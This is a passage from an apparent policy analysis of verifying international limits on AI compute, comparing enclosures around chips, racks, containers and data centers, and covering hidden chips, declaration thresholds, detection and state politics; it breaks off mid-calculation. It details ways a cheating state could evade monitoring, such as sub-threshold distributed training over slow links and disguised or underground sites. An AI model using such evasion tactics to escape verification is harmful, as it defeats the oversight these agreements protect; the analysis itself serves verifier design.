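The delay matters because companies are building so much now. Petrie and Aarne wanted their devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, since AI developers may still be using data centers built from 2025 to 2030 long afterward. New chips will come too late for most of these buildings. Ansari adds that hardware rules are easiest to impose while only a few companies can make advanced chips, and that this period may last no longer than it takes to develop the new hardware. A government that wants to cover today's hardware has to rely on retrofits, whatever it asks chipmakers to do for the next generation.

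Baker and colleagues also think outside devices may be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. This gives the rack and the data center a clear advantage in the near term. Single-chip enclosures make repairs by far the easiest and thorough inspections by far the cheapest, but they are hard to afford and will take a long time to become available.

| Sealed unit | Chance of a failed chip within a year | Practical repair method | Inspections if 1,000 chips are compromised | Equipment budget at 1% of hardware cost | Main delay |
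|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 9% | Replace the whole unit | 298 of 100,000 | $560 | New casings, or 3.7 to 7.9 years for new chips |
| Server | 53% | Supervised repair | 295 of 12,500 | $4,400 | Developing a tamper-proof casing |
| Rack | 99.9% | Supervised repair after one or two failures | 267 of 1,389 | $40,000 | Building and testing the taps |
| Container | Almost 100% | Spare capacity and yearly recall | 183 of 348 | $160,000 | Developing the whole system |
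| Data center | Almost 100% | Ordinary repairs, with checks on parts at the doors | All five, if one of five sites is compromised | $56 million | None for guards and cameras; gateways need building and testing |

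## Hardware that lies outside every enclosure

The costs and inspection odds at each size apply only to hardware that the verifier knows about. A state could keep every seal at the imaginary site intact and pass every inspection while training a forbidden model in another building. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus more on controlling known chips than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They argue that successful verification depends on finding hidden chips, because a verifier that can't find them monitors only what a state chooses to show.

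### Which chips each size misses

An enclosure around a single chip moves with the chip, so a smuggled chip either keeps reporting to the verifier or stops reporting. This works only for chips that have an enclosure. An older chip in a warehouse, built without one, never sent reports, so nobody notices that they are missing.

A boundary around a data center covers both old and new chips, because cameras and gateways don't depend on what is inside the chips. However, the verifier has to know that the data center exists. Sealed racks and containers can also hold old chips, and they can remain traceable when they move, but somebody has to declare the chips first.

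Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, say their scheme for sealed chips would also need a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers, so that nobody could stockpile unprotected chips at an unregistered site. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would remain, but think the scheme could still govern the most powerful models. Whether they are right depends on how many chips are missing from the registry and what those chips could do together.

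### How many chips are unaccounted for

The research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

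Finding out which buildings the chips are in is harder. Epoch has identified large sites that hold 15 percent of them, or about 3 million. The other 17 million aren't necessarily hidden, since Epoch looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources. A government could order the known owners to say where their chips are.

Very few of these chips, if any, have security features that a rival state could rely on. None has a guarantee processor, and a state with physical access can defeat the confidential computing on newer chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the only feasible way to monitor today's chips, short of destroying them, is to gather them in known places.

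Even if 9 percent of the remaining chips failed every year and nobody repaired any, almost 14 million of today's 20.2 million would still work after four years.

### What an unseen 20 percent could do

Harack and colleagues ask how worried a verifier should be if its system works perfectly but covers only 80 percent of the prover's hardware. They say there is no short answer, because the right level of worry depends on the political reasons for the agreement.

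Hidden chips do limited damage to an agreement meant to keep two states' AI capacity roughly equal. A state that hides 20 percent of its chips has a quarter more than it declares, which its rival might tolerate. But if the agreement is meant to stop anyone from training a certain kind of model, the verifier has to consider how quickly the hidden chips could train it.

Suppose the imaginary site's 100,000 chips are a company's entire stock and 20,000 of them are not monitored. At 4×10^14 useful operations per second each, those 20,000 chips would take 145 days to train a model that requires 10^26 operations. All 100,000 chips would take 29 days, so training on only the unmonitored chips would take five times as long but could still be finished within half a year.

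For a country, the same percentage can be far more dangerous. The table assumes that all the unseen chips work on one training run without losing efficiency, which is optimistic for the largest stock.

| Total stock | Unseen 20 percent | Time to perform 10^25 operations | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 2,000 | 145 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 chips (the imaginary site) | 20,000 | 14 days | 145 days |
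| 5 million chips (an assumed national stock) | 1 million | 7 hours | 3 days |

For a rule of this kind, the verifier should therefore limit the number of unseen chips rather than their share of the stock. About 800 chips can perform 10^25 operations in a year. To keep the number of unseen chips below 800, the verifier would have to cover 99.2 percent of a stock of 100,000 chips, but 99.98 percent of a stock of 5 million.

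That level of coverage seems unachievable while perhaps a million chips worldwide have no known owner. Coverage also affects how much to spend on enclosures, because a design that can catch 100 misused chips at a declared site adds little if the same state may have 20,000 chips elsewhere.

### The smallest cluster that owners must declare

A declaration threshold is the size above which an owner must report a group of chips. It determines how much computing may legally stay outside every enclosure and how many places the verifier has to watch.

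President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a very high threshold. According to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, the order covered data centers with fast internal networks and a top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their standard 16-bit speed, so the imaginary site would have fallen just short.

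The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets the threshold about 6,000 times lower. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over any network. Three eight-chip servers in one building would be over the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals whose thresholds are equivalent to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s.

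MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s follows from the treaty's limits on training. The treaty would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and prohibit runs above 10^24. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, 16 H100s would pass the first limit in about a week but need two years to reach the second. Very few individuals own that many chips, so the threshold would rarely affect hobbyists. Scher and colleagues say the number might have to drop to 8, although even 16 would be hard to enforce.

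A low threshold greatly increases the number of places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. These figures include data centers of every kind. Lowering the threshold from 10,000 H100s to 100 could mean checking 8 to 90 times as many sites.

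To deal with this, Scher and colleagues would require owners of small clusters to send their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. They would still own the chips, and each state would have 120 days to complete the move. Large data centers could stay where they are. Under this plan, a low threshold favors large enclosures. If the small clusters stayed where they were, the verifier would need sealed servers or racks at thousands of addresses.

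Each state would also submit a register of its chips, listing their location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer two weeks ahead. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. At the imaginary site, inspectors could have to issue up to 25 certificates a day.

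Scher and colleagues also consider a gradual start, in which sites with more than 100,000 chips register within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days. This would give the verifier time to build up its search for small sites, but also give a cheater more time to hide chips.

### Training across many small sites

Any threshold gives owners a reason to stay just below it. An operator could split 20,000 chips into 1,250 groups of 16, put them in different buildings and train one model on all of them. The treaty would prohibit this because the groups would be working together, but the verifier would have to discover that they were.

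This used to be impractical because, according to *Agora* (2026), ordinary large-scale training relies on very fast connections with a known layout, identical chips, and a stable stock of hardware that belongs to one operator. Scattered groups of chips may have none of these. But DiLoCo and similar methods, in which groups share results only occasionally, make the fast connections much less important. According to Kryś, Sharma and Egan in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, these methods cut traffic between chips by a factor of a thousand or more.

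Rahman (2026) notes that, in theory, DiLoCo methods could train a large model over links slower than 100 megabits per second, compared with more than 400 gigabits per second in modern data centers. For a model with 72 billion weights, sending one full gradient at 100 megabits per second would take more than three hours. Sending a thousandth as much data would cut the average transfer time to about 12 seconds per training step.

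Such a link is also 250 times slower than the 25 gigabits per second in MIRI's definition, so the speed limit alone wouldn't catch it. Rahman points out that heat and power readings wouldn't reveal groups below the monitoring threshold either. Regulators would have to monitor networks or visit in person, and even if they found one group, they might not be able to prove it was part of a larger operation.

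Results from 2026 show that this kind of training works for fairly large models. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, trained a 10-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens using computers around the world. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a 72-billion-weight model over ordinary internet connections, on computers that anyone could contribute. The model performed competitively with models from centralized data centers. The developers suspect, but did not establish, that the remaining differences came mainly from the training data and methods, which would suggest that the slow connections did little harm.

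These projects are still much smaller than the largest training runs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. By that estimate, INTELLECT-1 took about 6×10^22 operations, enough to require approval under MIRI's treaty. A 72-billion-weight model would reach the treaty's prohibited level of 10^24 operations after about 2.3 trillion tokens, but it would need about 230 trillion to reach 10^26.

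How much efficiency operators lose depends heavily on the method. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes a test in which eight A100 chips trained a model with 800 million weights, sharing the work of processing very long texts. Training was more than 20 times slower over 300-megabit internet links than over 100-gigabit links, but compressing the traffic made it almost as fast. However, the model was about 90 times smaller than Covenant-72B.

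Adding more groups can also make the finished model worse, because the groups' copies diverge between exchanges. *SPICE* (2026) describes a method in which each copy sends a small part of its weights to many others instead of a large part to a few. The method limited the loss of quality as the number of copies grew, and training kept much of its speed when links temporarily slowed down.

Memory is another obstacle for small groups, because in DiLoCo each group has to hold the entire model along with the working data for training. MIRI originally defined clusters only by computing speed and network connections. It later recognized in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that this left distributed training as a loophole. The full treaty text therefore also limits an undeclared cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. At 16 bytes per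 weight, a typical figure for training, that is enough for a model with about 80 billion weights.

The memory limit that MIRI added may not stay effective for long. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a method for reducing the memory that each machine needs. The researchers used it to train a model with 2 billion weights over the internet on 16 separate GPUs, each with only 48 gigabytes of memory, and got results comparable to centralized training. The model was tiny by current standards, but the method could make the limit easier to get around.

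A scheme that monitors only large sites is therefore already inadequate for limits around 10^23 or 10^24 operations. It still has some value for a limit of 10^26, because nobody has publicly shown training on that scale over slow links, and a state that relied on such training would take a considerable risk. But given the trend, the pessimistic assumption of Harack and colleagues, that scattered training will lose little efficiency, seems a sensible basis for a treaty meant to last several years.

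### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because many small sites can now operate as one. Chips also originate in only a few places. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't realistic at present.

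Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and delivery until it reached a monitored site. If this worked, the verifier would have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think that it could work today and that governments could halt chip production if it didn't.

For existing chips, investigators would have to start with sales records. Scher and colleagues suggest comparing the records of chipmakers and server manufacturers with what owners declare. They expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through traceable channels. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds customs data, which can show where important components crossed a border.

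Many smuggled chips are missing from these records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would fill the imaginary site. The wide range also shows how uncertain any starting inventory would be. Police could investigate repair shops and pose as buyers to find some of these chips. A firmware update could make others report their location, but owners could refuse to install it.

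Hidden chips are hardest to find when the government itself is hiding them. A company has to deceive authorities who can seize its records and search its buildings, but a state controls those authorities and can give foreign inspectors a doctored register. Its rivals therefore need evidence from sources it doesn't control.

### What a hidden site looks like from outside

Satellites can find large data centers mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but may need an array of cooling towers. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with many towers stands out.

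At 1,000 chips, operators can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. At 100 chips, everything fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller sites.

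The table shows how these limits would affect an operator trying to hide 20,000 chips. The times assume the same 8-bit arithmetic as MIRI's calculation.

| Chips at each site | Sites needed | Power per site | Time for one site to perform 10^24 operations | Visibility from above, without a disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 10 MW | about 1 day | Good, because of the large cooling equipment |
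| 1,000 | 20 | 1 MW | 12 days | Poor, because many other buildings look similar |
| 100 | 200 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | Almost none |
| 16 | 1,250 | about 16 kW | 2 years | Almost none |

Scher and colleagues reach a similar estimate. They consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious about owners who actively hide a site, and say nobody can rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also warn that their figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better, but they don't publish their success rates.

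An operator could put the chips underwater or underground. Teague and colleagues conclude that an undersea training site equivalent to 100,000 H100s could work, but only under demanding conditions. It would be easiest to discover during construction, because few companies can build the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked. Once the site was running, maintenance trips might be the clearest sign of it. Mines and artificial caverns look more practical as hiding places, because technicians could reach the chips far more easily and the operator could pass off the construction as ordinary mining.

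Electricity use is harder to hide at large sites, because they need substations and transmission lines that satellites can see. But a power line doesn't show what the electricity is for. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a data center. A data center could also be disguised as a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 such mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, enough for about 10 million H100s.

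Records from the power grid could narrow the search. States regard the details of their grids as sensitive, so Harack and colleagues suggest that secured computers could compare the prover's records with the verifier's estimates and report only the relevant discrepancies. Either side might still learn more than intended. The verifier could submit false estimates to find out where important power lines run, and the prover could learn what foreign intelligence agencies already know.

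None of these signs proves that a building contains AI chips, so the verifier also needs the right to inspect suspicious sites. Inspectors would easily recognize a large data center from the inside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that the IAEA's nuclear inspectors already use satellite images to check what states declare and to plan their visits.

### People who know about a hidden site

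A secret data center needs electricians, cooling technicians, network engineers and AI researchers, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification. All three can help find hidden sites, and none requires new hardware. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers likewise presents whistleblower protections as easy to introduce.

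It is much less clear how well whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence gathering work. Baker and colleagues say the success of a whistleblower program depends on how many accomplices the cheater needs and how loyal they are. Interviews can fail if people lie well, and a government can choose discreet staff or threaten their families. Intelligence agencies can operate without the other state's permission, but third parties may find it hard to check the agencies' reports.

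Splitting the chips among many sites makes each site harder to spot but involves more people and more purchases. If each site independently had a 10 percent chance of being exposed in a given year, the chance that no site was exposed that year would be 90 percent with one site, 66 percent with four and 12 percent with 20. The 10 percent figure is only an assumption, and a tiny site would probably be less likely to attract attention than a medium-sized one.

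A cheater might therefore do best with a few sites of several thousand chips each, small enough to escape a satellite search but few enough to run with a trusted staff. Four sites of 5,000 chips would hold the 20,000 chips in the earlier example, and even one could perform 10^25 operations in about two months. Sites of this size deserve much of the verifier's attention, although the published detection estimates are least informative about them.

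## What owners and governments will accept

A state can search for hidden data centers partly with its own satellites and spies, but it needs permission to seal or tap another state's hardware. The owner has good reason to hesitate, because evidence of compliance can also help an attacker. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. States believe that the openness needed to prove compliance will make them less secure, and this is the central political obstacle to some of the agreements in their report.

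The size of the enclosure changes who bears most of the risk. Chip-level verification mainly puts the chip's designer at risk, while taps on a rack access the data of the operator's customers. Inspectors in a data center learn facts about the host state, such as where its computing is concentrated.

### What each size exposes

A rival that has to trust the security features inside a chip will want to study their design. Aarne and Petrie warn that manufacturers often integrate these features tightly with the rest of their proprietary technology. Nvidia might therefore have to reveal much more than the part that does the verifying. The chip's owner worries instead that the designer left a weakness only the designer can use. Publishing the design may not remove that worry. Aarne and Petrie mention two published US encryption standards that people have suspected the National Security Agency of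 deliberately weakening.

One proposal is for rival blocs to design the protection together and justify every choice to each other. If they can't, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor and its own casing, one inside the other, so that neither has to trust the other's parts. In the proposal's example, this raises the cost of protection from 5 percent of the hardware cost to 10 percent. For the imaginary site, the extra 5 percent would be about $280 million.

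A rack with a network tap can keep the chip's design secret, but the operator has to store its customers' requests and answers for possible audits. The audits would examine very little of this data. If the site's chips produced 2,000 tokens per second each, and the verifier made 3,200 checks a year of 150 tokens each, it would check about one token in 13 billion. The stored records look like a bigger risk than the audits, because someone could steal a year of conversations that the operator might otherwise delete.

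If the unit is a whole data center, the owner has to admit foreign inspectors, who might plant listening devices or report the building's weak points. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that an inspector who visits a data center doesn't also see a weapons laboratory. The owner of a hidden military container needs to keep its location secret.

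| Boundary around | What the verifier learns | What the owner fears | Who could stop the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | Identity, approximate location and perhaps the amount of work done | A backdoor or a remote shutdown | The manufacturer, or whoever issues operating licenses |
| Server or rack | Fingerprints of the traffic and the results of audits | Leaks of customers' data or the model | Whoever controls the gateway or the permits |
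| Container | Which machines are inside and whether anyone has opened it | Discovery of its location | The verifier, by cutting contact and forcing a recall |
| Data center | Address, layout, number of chips, power use and total traffic | Spying by inspectors, or an attack on a known address | Nobody from a distance, unless the gateways need keys from both sides |

### Chip location checks in the United States

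The best evidence on whether anyone will accept chip-level verification comes from the Chip Security Act, a much less ambitious proposal than a guarantee processor. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. It would require location checks on exported AI chips to make smuggling to China harder, but the checks wouldn't reveal what the chips compute.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists several acceptable methods. Auditors could visit the buyer's site, a US company that controls the chips could certify that none are missing, or the chips could answer timed signals from trusted servers. The draft is therefore compatible with a boundary around either the chip or the building. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft also prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and postpones more invasive measures,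 such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, senators planned to attach the bill to the annual defense bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 9 December the bill was not yet law, but The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) described it as part of the House's final version of the defense bill, which Congress expected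 to pass within days.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to location verification. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the scheme would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or up to about $12.5 million a year in total. The timed signals used to locate a chip expose none of the data it processes.

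In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, nevertheless called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview with *MIT Technology Review*. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine, but his account is plausible because Nvidia already sells something similar.

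That product, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, about as many as the imaginary site holds. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the product compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The announcement came the day before its chief executive was due to face Congress over reports that its chips had reached China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that calls the move a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The company seems to have accepted location checks under pressure, and only for certain foreign customers.

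Some lawmakers want to go further. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill requiring a license to operate an advanced GPU, and a check of that license before the chip could connect. The purpose is still to prevent smuggling, but such a system would also let whoever controls the licenses stop legally bought chips from running.

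### China's response to alleged backdoors

The Chinese government reacted to this possibility long before Congress passed anything. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20, a less powerful AI chip it sold in China. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the notice, in which the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. These are grounds for suspicion, but they don't show that the H20 contained a backdoor.

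Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argues that they never should. Transformer points out that timed location checks require neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. That is technically correct, but a foreign government may care more about who can change the chip's firmware later.

Within weeks, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the warnings were strongest for government and national security work. China may therefore tolerate some foreign control over chips used for ordinary commercial work that it would reject for chips used in sensitive work.

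China probably had a commercial motive as well as a security one, because it is trying to build up its own chip industry and fear of Nvidia's chips helps domestic suppliers. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the US chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That is an objection to export controls in general, so it is weak evidence of whether China would accept a chip-level scheme that it had helped to design. The evidence does suggest that China would reject a scheme that only the United States controlled.

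The effect of location checks on sales is also disputed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that the checks would let the United States approve more exports, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. Critics quoted by the bill's opponents fear that buyers will switch to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Both could be right about different customers, since a cloud company in Malaysia may accept tracking to get better chips and a ministry in Beijing may refuse it on any terms.

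### Inspections of data centers

There is less evidence about data center inspections, but companies do accept some of them. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to confirm that its products are where they are allowed to be. Its location records also help customers with audits by the US Commerce Department. If the Chip Security Act passes with the methods in its 2025 draft, on-site audits could become a standard way to comply.

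These visits differ greatly from inspections under a treaty. The visitor is a supplier or the government that approved the export, and customers who refuse may lose access to the chips. The visitor also counts the hardware but doesn't check what it computes. Neither the United States nor China appears to have offered to let the other's inspectors into its AI data centers. Harack and colleagues still expect that a few years of intense work could make rules on data-center computing verifiable in a politically acceptable way. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons. Evidence on how rival states behave when inspectors arrive has to come from arms control.

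### Inspectors at the gates of missile plants

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. American inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, day and night, for up to 13 years.

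The Votkinsk plant needed watching because it made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans feared that an SS-20 could leave the plant inside an SS-25's canister. The Soviets therefore had to declare shipments large enough to contain a banned missile. Inspectors could measure and weigh these shipments, image the inside of the canister with a machine and, up to eight times a year, have a canister opened. They had no general right to enter the workshops, and they could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile.

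Even this limited access led to a dispute in 1990, when the Americans began using their X-ray machine. The two sides disagreed about how to operate it, and the Soviets sent some missiles out without a scan. They settled the dispute, and monitoring continued until 2001. Harack and colleagues cite the INF Treaty as a case where better verification methods made an agreement possible.

Gate inspections would work much less well for computation, because a trained model fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be useful without ever leaving the data center, while a missile is many meters long and has to leave the factory before it is useful. The two superpowers also gave each other similar access to similar plants, whereas American companies design far more of the world's leading AI chips than Chinese companies do.

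The precedent is more useful for rules about chips. Guards at the hypothetical site could check chips entering or leaving for repairs without seeing what the other chips were doing. Inspectors could do similar checks at the gates of factories that package AI chips.

### Areas that nuclear inspectors do not enter

Nuclear safeguards offer another way to protect secrets within an inspected site. The IAEA divides a plant into material balance areas. Operators measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves each area and regularly count what is inside, and inspectors check the figures:

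material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The same calculation works for chips. If the imaginary site starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 9,000 and sends away 9,000, but inspectors count only 99,950 at the end, 50 are missing. Chips are easier to account for than uranium because inspectors can simply count them, whereas they have to weigh uranium and estimate how much of it is stuck in the pipes.

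The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, lets a state request a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors measure the nuclear material that crosses the boundary of that area, and the operator keeps the process inside confidential. An AI company could ask for a similar area around the racks where it tests a new chip or training method.

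The comparison with nuclear inspection fails for two reasons. First, uranium that leaves an area is no longer inside it, but a model can be copied out and still be there. Second, an inspector can learn most of what they need to know about a nuclear process by measuring the material that enters and leaves. In a data center, the forbidden activity may be the computation itself, and a closed area would be an ideal place to hide it.

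Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem at uranium enrichment plants, where the design of the centrifuges is secret but an operator could rearrange the pipes to produce bomb-grade material. In 1983 a group of countries with an interest in the technology agreed on a compromise that lets inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times a year.

A treaty on AI could also limit the size of the closed areas. About 800 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in a year, so to prevent a hidden run of that size, a verifier could allow no more than 11 of the imaginary site's 1,389 racks to be closed. That might be enough for the company's most sensitive experiments, but not for a secret project that needs thousands of chips. With newer chips, the verifier would have to allow fewer closed racks.

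### Who keeps working hardware after an exit

States also have to consider what happens if the agreement collapses. North Korea ended site-level verification at its Yongbyon nuclear complex in December 2002, when it removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It kept the reactor and the spent fuel, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors' equipment had let other states see what was happening, but couldn't stop it.

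A data center with guards and taps would be in the same position. Its owner could expel the inspectors, bypass the gateways and keep all 100,000 chips running. The owner could then finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Other states would know verification had stopped and would have about a month to respond.

Taps around racks have much the same result because the hardware works without them. If the racks encrypt finished models with keys from both sides, the departing state might lose access to those models, but it could train new ones. With secret containers, it would still have computing capacity that its rival couldn't easily find or attack.

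Small enclosures can change this because they can disable the chips. The gentlest method is an operating license that expires unless someone renews it. If every chip at the site has a 30-day license and the state withdraws on the day the licenses are renewed, it has just enough time for the 29-day training run. A three-day license would limit it to about 10^25 operations, but a renewal outage of more than three days would shut down an honest operator.

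Even three days would be far too long for a whole country, because the assumed national stock of 5 million chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 14 hours if all worked together without losing efficiency. Licenses can stop a state from continuing to use its chips for years after it leaves, but they can't reliably prevent one quick training run.

Someone has to renew the chips' licenses, and if the United States did, it could shut down China's chips during an unrelated crisis. Aarne and Petrie think one bloc could build the protective casings for the other's chips, but not the guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways.

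Requiring both states to approve every renewal would let either one shut down all the chips in both countries, even though it looks fairer. A state with 20,000 hidden chips might benefit from a shutdown, since its hidden chips would be the only ones still running. Aarne and Petrie's work on rules for guarantee processors includes a baseline ruleset as a fallback. If chips switched to such rules when the two states disagreed, and could still perform ordinary inference, a refusal to renew would do less damage. The fallback would also let a state that left the agreement keep some of its capacity.

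| Arrangement | What a departing state keeps | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and gateways at a data center | All of its chips | A large training run within weeks |
| Taps around racks | All of its chips, but perhaps not its locked models | The same |
| Sealed containers | All of its chips, in secret locations | Its rival can't find the hardware |
| Chips with expiring licenses | All of its chips until the licenses expire | Whoever controls renewal can shut down honest owners |
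| Chips that destroy themselves if someone opens the casing | Chips that still obey the old rules, or none if it breaks the seals | Accidents and false alarms destroy legal hardware |

Built-in disabling would make an agreement more durable once in force, because a state would gain less by leaving. It would probably also make the agreement harder to reach, because a government that isn't sure it wants to stay will be reluctant to install equipment that penalizes it for leaving. A notice period is a milder option, but it works only if the departing state obeys the rules until the period ends. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, which the United States gave in February 2019 before leaving that August.

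### Which boundary intrudes less

Supporters of small boundaries can point out that such boundaries leave the rest of the building alone. A sealed chip can confirm that it followed a rule without anyone seeing its data or visiting the site. The operator can also exclude hardware that the rule doesn't cover, such as the machines that run its payroll, whereas a boundary around the whole data center would include those too. Harack and colleagues similarly argue, in favor of governing AI through its hardware, that detailed controls can reduce disruption to permitted uses.

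But a small boundary is closer to the data and may be able to interfere with the work. A guarantee processor can read everything that enters a chip, and its software can change. A meter on the building's power supply measures only total power use and cannot read a customer's message or turn off a GPU. Large boundaries also work with the chips that companies already own, so chipmakers don't have to reveal their designs. An operator that worries mainly about sabotage or stolen data may find an inspector at the door less intrusive than a guarantee processor.

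The choice therefore depends on whether the owner is more afraid of people in the building or of hidden functions in the hardware. China's response to the H20 suggests that it is more afraid of hidden functions, at least in American chips for sensitive uses. For those chips, a boundary around the whole data center might suit China better, if it could search the inspectors' equipment and limit where they went. Armed forces that refuse all visits would have to accept more technology inside their machines, or give up rules that require detailed evidence.

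Commercial operators will probably also care how their customers react. A cloud company is unlikely to lose business by telling customers that inspectors count its chips and read its power meter. It would have more trouble explaining that a foreign government may have a sample of their conversations rerun, even if only a sealed computer ever reads them.

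## Combining sizes in one scheme

An owner and a verifier can combine sizes by nesting enclosures, for example by putting sealed chips inside a tapped rack, or tapped racks inside a guarded building. A cheater then has to get past several boundaries. Harack and colleagues think states with detailed AI agreements may well want boundaries around both chips and data centers.

Nesting also leaves more evidence. At the imaginary site, an answer to a user would leave one fingerprint at the rack's tap and another at the building's gateway, and in an audit the operator would have to produce data that match both. Nested boundaries can add layers of encryption too. If the rack and the building each encrypt a finished model with one key from each side, a thief needs all four keys to read it.

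### How much a second boundary helps

Suppose a forbidden transfer of data escapes the rack's check 10 percent of the time and the site's check 20 percent of the time. If the two checks fail independently, the calculation is simple:

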